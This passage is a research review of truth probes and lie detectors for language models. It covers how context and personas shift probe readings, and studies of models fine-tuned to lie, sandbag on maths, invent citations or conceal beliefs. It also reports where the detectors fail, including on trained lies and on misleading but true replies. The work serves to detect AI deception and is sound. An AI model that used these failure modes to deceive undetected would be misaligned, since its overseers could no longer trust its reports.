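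These results are good evidence that the types do not all rely on exactly the same direction. They do not show how much of the truth signal is specific to each type, because a probe can be accurate with even a small remaining difference between true and false activations if there is little noise along it. Ying and colleagues estimated the amount of sharing by fitting a model in which a probe's transfer score is the sum of the dimensions it shares with the test domain. The fit assigned most of the shared structure to groups of three to six domains. This estimate assumes that scores add up in this way, which the separate curves for AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine give some reason to doubt.

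### Base models and chat models

Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models to see whether post-training affects how models represent truth. They trained probes on fictional, logical, empirical and definitional truth and tested them on sycophancy.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The probes transferred better in the base models, and their directions were more similar to those of sycophancy probes. Both columns use the same questions, so question difficulty alone cannot explain the difference. Ying and colleagues infer that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may be why chat models are more sycophantic.

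The evidence for this explanation is limited. In the two Qwen models, the difference appeared only in probes trained with stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights. The researchers also did not test whether changing the geometry changes how often a model gives in to users, so post-training could cause both changes separately.

Other work also found that sycophancy and factual truth are at least partly distinct. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied small Gemma and Llama models that abandoned correct answers after a user expressed doubt. The directions it found for this behaviour overlapped little with "truthful" directions from earlier work. In Gemma, some of the attention heads most useful for changing the behaviour focused on the user's doubt, so these directions may partly reflect a response to disagreement.

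### Steering with general and narrow directions

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what a model says. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question they measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Shifting the activations at layer 15 by a fixed amount along one of the 14 domain-specific directions raised the difference in log-probability between correct and wrong answers by an average of 0.05, which increased the ratio of correct to wrong probability by about 5%. The same shift along the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7%.

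These effects were small and mostly changed the model's confidence instead of reversing its preference. They were largest for questions on which the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The helpful directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while SimpleQA tests only facts. In support of this, the sycophancy-specific direction lowered the difference even more than the general one did. The method may also have contributed. Ying and colleagues took their directions from trained classifiers, and in Marks and Tegmark's 13B model such directions had steered less well than difference-in-means directions. Some of Marks and Tegmark's directions also steered verdicts on a topic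 outside their training data, so the result for this one general direction does not show that general truth directions cannot steer.

In their discussion, Ying and colleagues concede that the general directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones", and that only the specific ones may influence the model's output. The sum of perpendicular directions illustrates this possibility. But the general direction cannot be a sum of the specific directions they tested, because they extracted those after removing the general direction, which made them all perpendicular to it. If it is a sum, its parts must be other domain-specific signals, which that step had already removed or reduced.

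Baez and colleagues also found that separate directions worked better than a combined one for reducing sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With one combined direction, the lowest sycophancy rates they reached without making too many responses unclassifiable were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. With a separate direction for each, the rates fell to 9% and 7%. Part of this gain comes from having two adjustable strengths instead of one, which gives the researchers more combinations to choose from.

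## How premises, instructions and personas move the probe's reading, 2025–2026

Most truth probes score statements in isolation. In ordinary use, a statement follows other text, which may include a premise that supports it, an instruction to answer wrongly, or a persona who would assert it. Ying and colleagues' probes had already failed when the model was instructed to produce falsehoods. If context changes a probe's score, the direction may reflect what the model represents as true, or only what is true according to the surrounding text.

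Context can also change the truth direction itself, as Poulis and colleagues found in *How Context Shapes Truth* when they added a question to the prompt. In the four models they tested, the directions with and without context were roughly perpendicular in early layers and closer together in the middle layers. Most other studies keep one direction fixed and measure how scores along it change.

### Premises that support or contradict a statement

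In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues put premises before a statement and measured how its score changed. They used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo-7B. One dataset has school science questions. An example prompt contains the question of when New York has its shortest days, the premise that December falls in winter there, and the statement that the answer "June" is correct. To deny a premise, the researchers changed "is correct" to "is incorrect". The other dataset describes pictures that the model cannot see. The premise might be that four children are playing in water, and the statement that the children are wet.

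A model's belief in a statement could respond to a premise in three ways. A prior belief is unaffected by the premise. A conditional belief is formed as if the text were true, so affirming a supporting premise makes the statement more probable and denying it makes the statement less probable. A marginal belief depends on the model's own view of the premise, so it stays the same whether the text affirms or denies the premise. Schouten and colleagues regard conditional and marginal beliefs as equally valid.

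The table gives the average probability of truth that logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B assigned to statements. Some probes were trained on statements alone, and others on statements that followed affirmed premises.

| Dataset and training | Statement follows from premise: affirmed | Statement follows from premise: denied | Statement contradicts premise: affirmed | Statement contradicts premise: denied |
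|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, no premises in training | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Science, premises in training | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Pictures, no premises in training | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Pictures, premises in training | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

On science questions, affirming a premise instead of denying it moved the scores in the right direction, even for probes trained without premises. Schouten and colleagues found no layer in Llama-2-7B where a probe was both accurate and unaffected by premises. These directions therefore do not reveal a prior belief that is independent of the prompt.

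Denying the premise made much less difference for picture descriptions than for science premises. After the text had called a description incorrect, statements that followed from it still scored 0.81 with one probe and 0.71 with the other. A rational reader would show the opposite pattern, because they could judge the science premises from general knowledge but would have only the text to go on for a picture they hadn't seen. Some of the pattern is reasonable, since a description of children in water can be wrong in one detail and the children can still be wet. Word association could also produce it, since "water" suggests "wet" whether or not the description is correct.

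Schouten and colleagues also measured how much irrelevant text moved the scores:

error = |score after irrelevant text − score alone| / |score after relevant premise − score alone|

If a relevant premise raises a score from 0.50 to 0.80 and an unrelated one lowers it from 0.50 to 0.35, the error is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. For Llama-2-7B probes trained without premises, average errors ranged from about 0.7 to 1.2, both for unrelated premises and for premises whose letters the researchers had replaced at random, so meaningless text could move a score about as far as a relevant premise did. Training with premises lowered the errors to between 0.4 and 0.8. The 13B model did not consistently do better than the 7B model. The ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it becomes very large when a relevant premise adds little to the information the model already encodes, although the researchers trimmed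 extreme values.

Instruction tuning made the scores in the later layers of OLMo-7B depend more on whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that tuned models are more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when those assertions conflict with the models' own assessments.

They then tested whether the direction causally affects these judgments. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" without shifting those of the statement that came next. Scores fell by up to about ten percentage points for statements that follow from the premises and rose for statements that contradict them. Directions found by difference-in-means and a variant of CCS had larger effects than those found by logistic regression. All the shifts had the same length, so the objection to Marks and Tegmark's comparison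 of methods does not apply.

The model evidently uses a premise's position along the direction to place the next statement along it. But the experiment again measured a probe score, so it does not show that the model's answers would change.

### Instructions to answer falsely

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues had models answer "True" or "False" to true and false statements under three prompts. One prompt told the model that it was honest and must assess the statement correctly, one told it that it was dishonest and must assess the statement incorrectly, and one gave neither instruction.

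A model that followed the dishonest instruction perfectly would have 0% accuracy. On affirmative statements, the instruction cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 97% to 10% and that of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct from 98% to 16%. It worked less well on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which still scored 60%, and hardly at all on Mistral-7B, which scored 92%.

Long and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token before the answer in the 8B Llama and the 9B Gemma. The probes predicted the instructed answer well under all three prompts. The researchers infer that the factual information remains in the model under the dishonest instruction and that later layers reverse the answer.

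The probe results do not establish this, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each prompt. Under the dishonest prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained on that prompt could predict the instructed answer whether the original truth direction had kept its sign or reversed. A more direct test would train a probe on the neutral prompt and apply it, unchanged, to activations from the dishonest prompt. An AUROC near 1 would mean that the direction still tracked truth, and an AUROC near 0 would mean that it tracked the instructed answer.

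Long and colleagues measured the shift with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They averaged the features over a dataset for each prompt and compared the averages. In Llama, the honest and neutral prompts gave nearly the same averages throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and more than 80% of active features in common. Both measures fell sharply in layers 10 to 16 when the honest prompt was compared with the dishonest one. The distance between the averages was largest at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

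These averages combine true and false statements, so they measure a reversal poorly. Suppose one feature is active only for true statements and another only for false ones. If the dishonest instruction swapped them, each feature's average would stay the same in a balanced dataset. The large shift must therefore include something besides a swap of "true" and "false", possibly a representation of the instruction itself. Some of the features that changed most were active almost only under one of the two prompts, as a feature representing the instruction would be.

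### Conversations that reversed the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, kept the probe fixed and changed the context. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and yes-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?". They gave the model each question with both answers, read the activation at "Yes" or "No", and computed

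margin = sum over questions of (score of correct answer − score of wrong answer)

A negative margin means that wrong answers mostly score higher than correct ones.

In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two reversed answers followed. The probe's margin for new science questions became negative. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the prompt called for, so they retrained it on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. To succeed on both, the new probe had to rank correct answers higher even when the prompt called for wrong ones.

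The researchers then tested the new probe on longer conversations and stories. Most of these were written by other models or people and replayed as if Gemma had taken part.

| Context | Effect on questions about its topic |
|---|---|
| Conversation about whether the model is conscious | Reversed |
| The same conversation with replies from Gemma itself | Reversed |
| Conversation in which the model praises chakras and calls itself a god | Reversed |
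| Two models argue about whether they are conscious | Switched back and forth with the speaker |
| Story about a civilisation inside the sun | Very little change |
| Story about a language model becoming conscious | Some change, much less than in the conversations |

In the consciousness and chakra conversations, the probe still ranked answers to general science questions correctly, so the conversations had not made the activations unreadable. Gemma's own answers changed similarly. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. On questions about its consciousness, accuracy fell from 86% to 36%, although scoring those answers as "correct" or not treats the question of whether a model has experiences as more settled than it is.

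The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that larger models may adapt more, but acknowledge that the 4B model may be worse at processing long contexts. Qwen3-14B also showed the opposite-day reversal, but it answered the consciousness questions too poorly for a useful test.

Lampinen and colleagues think the reversals reflect the role a model is playing, not a change in what it knows. Two results support this. In the argument between two models, the scores changed with the speaker. In the chakra conversation, adding a final turn in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them moved the margin a long way back towards the correct answers, though not above zero.

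They tested only a few conversations and read the activations after the answer, so these could not have caused it. In a separate experiment, they shifted activations just before the answer, along a direction that made "Yes" more likely in a plain prompt. After the chakra conversation, the same shift made "No" more likely on questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely.

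### A scholar from 1500

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether changes in a truth score cause changes in the answer. Ghosh posted this early result on the forum LessWrong on 20 November 2026. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar in 1500. The models then said that 41–89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3–6% without the persona. Their truth-probe scores for these claims also moved towards "true".

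Ghosh found that removing the truth direction reduced this effect by only 0–13%. If the model judged the claims by that direction, removing it should have undone much of the effect. If the persona raised endorsement from 5% to 65%, for example, reducing that increase by 13% would still leave endorsement at about 57%.

A second probe, at the position where the model produces its answer, gave a similar result. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1–18% of the persona's effect. The persona can change the truth score and the answer through separate routes, in which case the score predicts the answer without contributing much to it. Ghosh reports similar results when models wrote full sentences and when the persona came from fine-tuning.

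These findings don't contradict Marks and Tegmark's interventions, because adding a large enough shift along a direction can change a model's verdict even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to reach it. The findings also don't show that the model makes no use of truth, since it may hold the same information along other directions, a caution Barez and colleagues apply to all deletion experiments. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and is fairly confident about the persona's effect but less certain about the mechanism.

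Research on Anthropic's Claude models suggests how a probe's reading could differ from a model's answers. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* (2026) reports that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and an unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. A probe trained on complete statements might read the second mechanism while the model answers questions with the first.

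### Context sensitivity as a defect or as a sign of belief

A probe score that changes with the conversation looks like a defect to anyone who wants to check a model's honesty. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the blog version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, argues that prompting alone cannot reveal what a model believes, because the model can base its response on anything in the prompt. Probes were meant to avoid this problem by reading the activations directly, but the activations also depend on the prompt, and a long enough role-play can apparently change a probe's classifications along with the model's answers.

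However, beliefs should respond to evidence. Someone who learns that a town lies in the southern hemisphere should change their mind about when its days are shortest. Schouten and colleagues therefore argue that, when a statement has premises, researchers should judge a probe by whether its scores are logically consistent with one another as well as by its accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues' account of how truth features arise also gives a reason to expect some context sensitivity. If a model represents truth because this helps it predict the text that follows, tracking the kind of writer should help too.

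This defence covers changes in score caused by evidence, but not those caused by roles. In the argument about consciousness, the evidence hardly changes from one message to the next, yet the scores reverse when the speaker changes. Gibberish neither gives evidence about a statement nor presents it as true, so its effect on the scores is a defect on either interpretation.

A model may also have no single view for a probe to find. In The Decoder's report, Josh Batson of Anthropic compares asking what a model really believes to asking what a book really thinks when one page praises pizza and another praises pasta. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by defining a model's default belief as the position that its ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The paper checks this by sampling five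 answers to each question. Researchers can then test whether a probe still finds this position during a role-play, without deciding whether the model believes anything.

Testing whether a probe follows the persona requires varying the role while keeping the facts fixed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* allows this by including both false claims that the persona's era accepted and false claims that it would have rejected. A probe that follows the persona should score the accepted claims higher. Von Klinski and colleagues object that the user supplies the statements, which leaves open whether the model would make them itself.

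In their own test, the researchers have a model answer a question once as an ordinary assistant and once as a persona such as a flat-earther. They then place both answers after the flat-earther prompt, so that a probe can't separate true answers from false ones by recognising the prompt. If the direction tracks the model's default belief, the true answer should still score higher.

| Comparison | Score tracks the model's default view | Score tracks what the text or role presents as true |
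|---|---|---|
| Two speakers disagree, with the evidence unchanged | Stays the same | Changes with the speaker |
| Claims false today that the persona would accept or reject | Low for both | Higher for the accepted claims |
| True answer and persona's answer after the same persona prompt | True answer scores higher | Persona's answer scores higher |

These comparisons can show what a direction tracks, but not whether the model relies on it. A stricter experiment would have the model play the scholar from 1500 and, in the same conversation, do a task outside the role, such as marking a modern astronomy exam. If the probe scored the scholar's astronomy as true while the model marked the exam correctly, the score would reflect only the role. If the model also marked the exam by the scholar's astronomy, and shifting the activations back along the direction corrected the marking, the direction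 would behave much more like a belief.

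## Truth directions as lie detectors, 2025–2026

Bürger and colleagues' classifier, trained only on true and false statements, also detected lies with 93.8% accuracy on clear-cut role-play replies. Most later lie detectors instead learned from labels that record whether the researchers told the model to be honest or to deceive. Such a probe, called a deception probe below, could detect lies without using a truth direction, so its successes and failures are weak evidence about truth directions.

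### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, is the basis for much of the later work. Its main training set puts the same factual statement after two different instructions, one to play an honest person and one to play a dishonest person. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe never trains on the last five tokens of a statement, so its training data includes the activations for "The blue whale is the..." but not for the word that makes the sentence true or false. Since the remaining words are identical under both instructions, the probe can only learn how the instruction changes the activations.

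Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on situations unlike its training data, including concealed insider trading and sandbagging on a safety evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression separated deceptive replies from text unrelated to deception better than difference-in-means did.

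The original study also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method described in the original study averages the probe's scores over each ordinary reply, then picks the cut-off that 1% of replies exceed. The code instead picked the cut-off that 1% of individual tokens exceed. With the corrected cut-off, the share of role-play lies caught fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

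The probe also flags some honest replies as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues cite later tests in which such probes flagged fiction and harmless role-play, perhaps because the probes partly distinguish recalling facts from creative writing.

Natarajan and colleagues then tried the same method on Gemma-2-9B with ten deception datasets. The AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 (worse than guessing) to 0.984. When they trained 2,000 probes with different settings, the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5%. Using the wording that did best on held-out validation examples raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797, which partly reflects luck.

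Yet probes trained on each dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Deceptive and honest replies were easy to tell apart within a dataset, but no single direction worked well on all ten. Azizian and colleagues had found the same pattern for correct and incorrect answers.

### Liars' Bench

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, tests lie detectors on more kinds of lie, using Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the models lie because of a prompt and others because of fine-tuning. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes several of the settings:

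- The prompt instructs the model to deceive, and it gives a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right.
- A user states a harmful purpose, and the model falsely denies knowing the answer.
- A user states a harmful purpose, and the model picks a different multiple-choice answer from the one it normally gives.
- The model claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

The benchmark's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies accepted, so guessing gives 0.5. Cooney and colleagues report scores near 0.5 in many settings for both Apollo's deception probes and an older detector that asks the model unrelated questions after a suspected lie.

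Misplaced cut-offs and wrong labels could each explain some of these scores. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the multiple-choice answers for Llama 3.3 70B, and its results differed from the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest replies. If the label was wrong in every such case, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.765.

### Truth probes and deception probes on the same lies

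Von Klinski and colleagues used their persona test to compare truth probes with deception probes. They wrote about 100 yes-no questions for each of 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B gave 8,916 responses, half as an ordinary assistant and half in character. An in-character answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the assistant's answer.

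In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so the prompt reveals the label. In the second, both answers follow the persona prompt. In two further tests, truth conflicts with a possible confound. The likelihood test uses a prompt with examples that reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one. The compliance test uses a prompt that asks for an answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer has them, as in "[11]", and the right answer is in round brackets, as in "(13)".

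The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Labels | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements alone | Truth | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.070 |
| Statements as replies in a chat | Truth | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo) | Deception | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays with a reason to deceive or be honest (Apollo) | Deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
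| Answers to "Did you lie?" | Deception | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | Deception | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| Statements in a chat, plus questions whose prompt demands a wrong answer | Truth | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two of the earlier probes that did well in the first test had nearly the same accuracy in the second. They were the truth probe trained on chat replies and the deception probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt. In both training sets, true and false replies follow the same kind of prompt, so the label can't be predicted from the prompt. The other deception probes were trained on honest and deceptive examples with different prompts, and they lost much of their accuracy when the prompt no longer indicated the label.

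Both truth probes also passed the likelihood test, which is further evidence that a truth direction does not simply measure how probable a text is. They failed the compliance test almost completely, ranking nearly every wrong but correctly formatted answer above the right one. The chat version may have learned compliance from its training data, in which the user asks for a fact and a false statement does not meet the request. This can't explain why the probe trained on statements alone also failed, since those statements came without a request. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that post-training may cause the model's activations to link dishonesty with breaking instructions.

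The probe in the last row was designed to separate truth from compliance. It was trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, and on questions with prompts that call for a wrong answer, with labels that always match the facts. The perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising because the training data remove both confounds. The 0.976 on personas is more impressive because a probe trained on a few simple topics had to classify claims about moon landings and medieval medicine. Its AUROC on the persona tests was at least 0.900 in all three models.

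This is strong evidence that a direction learned from simple facts can separate truth from falsehood during role-play. Other confounds probably remain, because in Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed the confound tests almost perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested only single questions, not long conversations like those that reversed the scores in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

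### Why lies are hard to label

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to claim that the sky is green, and a lie detector rates the claim as honest. The detector may have missed a lie, but the training may also have changed what the model represents as true, or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex. The output and the score are the same in all three cases, so researchers who assume the model is lying may count a correct result as a failure.

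Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to progress on deception detection is the difficulty of telling whether a model's behaviour is deceptive. They compare the problem to a dog that doesn't need the toilet but whines at the door, then plays in the garden once it is let out. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Watching how it behaves with a sceptical owner would help to show which explanation is right. Researchers can similarly vary the circumstances described in a language model's prompt and check whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model were following a deceptive strategy.

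Prompted lies have the same problem. Smith and colleagues point out that a model told to play a deceptive character may just be following an instruction to write fiction. A prompt can also apparently change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts its earlier answer may not be lying.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a Claude model to solve maths problems well only when the prompt contained a password. To test whether the model could detect its mistakes without the password, they had it continue the conversation, including the user's next message. It generated admissions of error for 77% of its wrong solutions, but also for 40% of its correct ones, so the admissions are ambiguous evidence that it detected its mistakes.

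Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of publicly available models that researchers had trained to deceive or hide something. For most families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many of these models derive from Llama 3.3 70B, which also gives unreliable answers about itself. Without any training to deceive, it said it had hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

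To label a model's statement as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues note that test sets can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect.

### Models with hidden beliefs

To reduce this uncertainty, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The models are versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B with seven types of hidden behaviour:

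- Two types assume that the user is female or male, but deny knowing the user's gender.
- One deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English, but not in other languages.
- The other four avoid helping with requests that could increase animal suffering, flatter apparent Anthropic researchers, invent academic citations, or promote themselves over rival models.

The researchers wrote a system prompt describing each behaviour and used it to collect the original model's responses to about 2,000 questions. Another model made small corrections to the responses. The researchers then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the original model on the corrected responses, including the reasoning. In one example, a user asks whether the model thinks the user is male or female. The model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female but should deny it, then answers that it has no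 information about the user's gender.

Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. But the models had learned to write this reasoning in training, so it might not reflect how they arrived at their answers. The researchers therefore tested whether the belief affected tasks unlike the training data. For example, they asked the models to translate a first-person sentence whose verb ending in French depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 versions used the hidden gender in 60% of such tasks and the Qwen 3.6 versions in 78%, compared with 49% for a similar model from Liars' Bench. On 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

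A perfect score was unlikely because a model can often give a good answer without using the hidden belief. The results make a pure reflex less likely for the gender and maths models. Cooney and colleagues did not run this transfer test on the other four types, so the evidence for those beliefs is weaker.

### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors. None was trained on labels for whether statements were true, so the study tests deception probes rather than truth directions.

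| Detector | How it works |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's reasoning and reply, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied |
| Apollo probe | A classifier trained on facts after honest or dishonest instructions scores the activations of the reply |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Researchers ask "Did you lie in the last message?", and a classifier trained on honest and deceptive conversations scores the activation at the yes or no |
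| Unrelated questions | A classifier scores how strongly the model favours yes over no on 50 unrelated questions asked after the reply |

They trained the last three separately for every model and set each cut-off so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies.

The prompted lies came from trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The model then answered each question twice, once under one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and once under one of 64 that encouraged lying, for example through pressure, role-play or a direct instruction.

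Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, every detector tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlations between balanced accuracy and capability, measured by a general index of benchmark results, ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Median balanced accuracy was 0.84 for the Apollo probe, 0.82 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.81 for the unrelated questions.

The trend has large exceptions. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B but only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the study. The judge scored 0.98 on Kimi K2.6 but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 on Gemma 3 27B, two older models that don't write out their reasoning by default. Part of the judge's improvement may therefore come from having more text to read. Cooney and colleagues see the trend as some evidence that more capable models represent their own honesty in a more accessible way.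 The correlation can't establish this, since the models also differ in age, size and training.

The probes and the unrelated questions did much worse on the models trained to lie. The table compares these models with the Qwen models they are based on, which lied because of a prompt.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
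|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply about 75% of the time. But its cut-off was in the wrong place, so its balanced accuracy was only 0.52. If its false-alarm rate had stayed at 1%, it would have caught only about 5% of the lies.

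To test whether training to lie had caused the decline, Cooney and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompt about the user's gender without fine-tuning it. The Apollo probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, and the unrelated-questions detector had 0.51, so both fail on this kind of lie even when it comes from a prompt. Denying knowledge of the user's gender is quite different from giving a wrong answer to a trivia question, because the false claim is about the model itself. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably did cause its decline on the trained version.

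The judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so a reader of the reasoning had a good chance of spotting each lie. They acknowledge that this favours the judge. The score does not measure how well the judge would do on a model whose reasoning left out the belief.

They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may still be useful alongside other auditing methods. The two base models are closely related, and the training method may produce lies that resemble prompted ones. Lies that emerge in ordinary training could look different in the activations. The capability trend covers only prompted lies, so it's unknown whether detection of trained lies also improves with capability.

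### Asking the model instead

A simpler detector needs no access to activations. Wang and colleagues quoted a conversation back to the model that had produced it and asked whether it contained false statements. They did this in five settings, three of which used Claude models trained to lie or conceal knowledge. The average AUROC was 0.82, and it rose to 0.88 when they first fine-tuned the model on unrelated examples of honest behaviour. Training a model to lie about one subject did not reliably make it misjudge the same lies in a separate conversation.

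Wang and colleagues report that probes did worse, but they give no average to compare with the 0.82. They tried probes on only a few datasets and stopped after poor early results. They call the method truth probing, but they trained the probes on honest and dishonest instructions and on role-plays, so these were deception probes too. With settings close to Apollo's, a probe for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an AUROC of 0.696 on role-play lies, compared with 0.964 in the original study of Llama. Using only the last token raised the Haiku probe's AUROC to 0.816.

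One result suggests that narrower features can do better. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong multiple-choice answers to users with harmful intentions, a single sparse-autoencoder feature for "correct multiple-choice answer" identified the lies perfectly, but it would be of little use for open-ended replies. Other groups have been more optimistic about lie detection, including the research organisation FAR.AI, which reported positive findings in 2026.

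### Misleading statements that are not false

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because true statements can mislead. In an American court case, a witness was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true but falsely implied that he had never had one himself.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested truth probes on replies that mislead without being false. The probes were trained on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, using the outputs of the ten most informative attention heads. The test had 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and one such misleading answer. For example, a model asked what industry the chip maker Broadcom is in could mislead by replying that the company originally made LEDs.

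The table shows the share of answers each probe classified as false. Some probes were trained and tested on standalone statements, others on statements that answered a question in a short dialogue.

| Model and format | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
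| Gemma-2-9B, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Probes trained on bare statements caught lies much more often than they did misleading answers. Berger concludes that a lie detector can miss deception that involves no false statement, and that training on dialogues reduces this problem.

For a measure of truth, however, the rates for misleading answers are too high. These answers are not false, so a probe that detected only falsehood should flag them no more often than honest ones. The probes flagged them about two to three times as often with bare statements, and up to twelve times as often in dialogues. The dialogue probes may be responding to replies that don't properly answer the question, which would make them better at detecting deception but worse at measuring truth.

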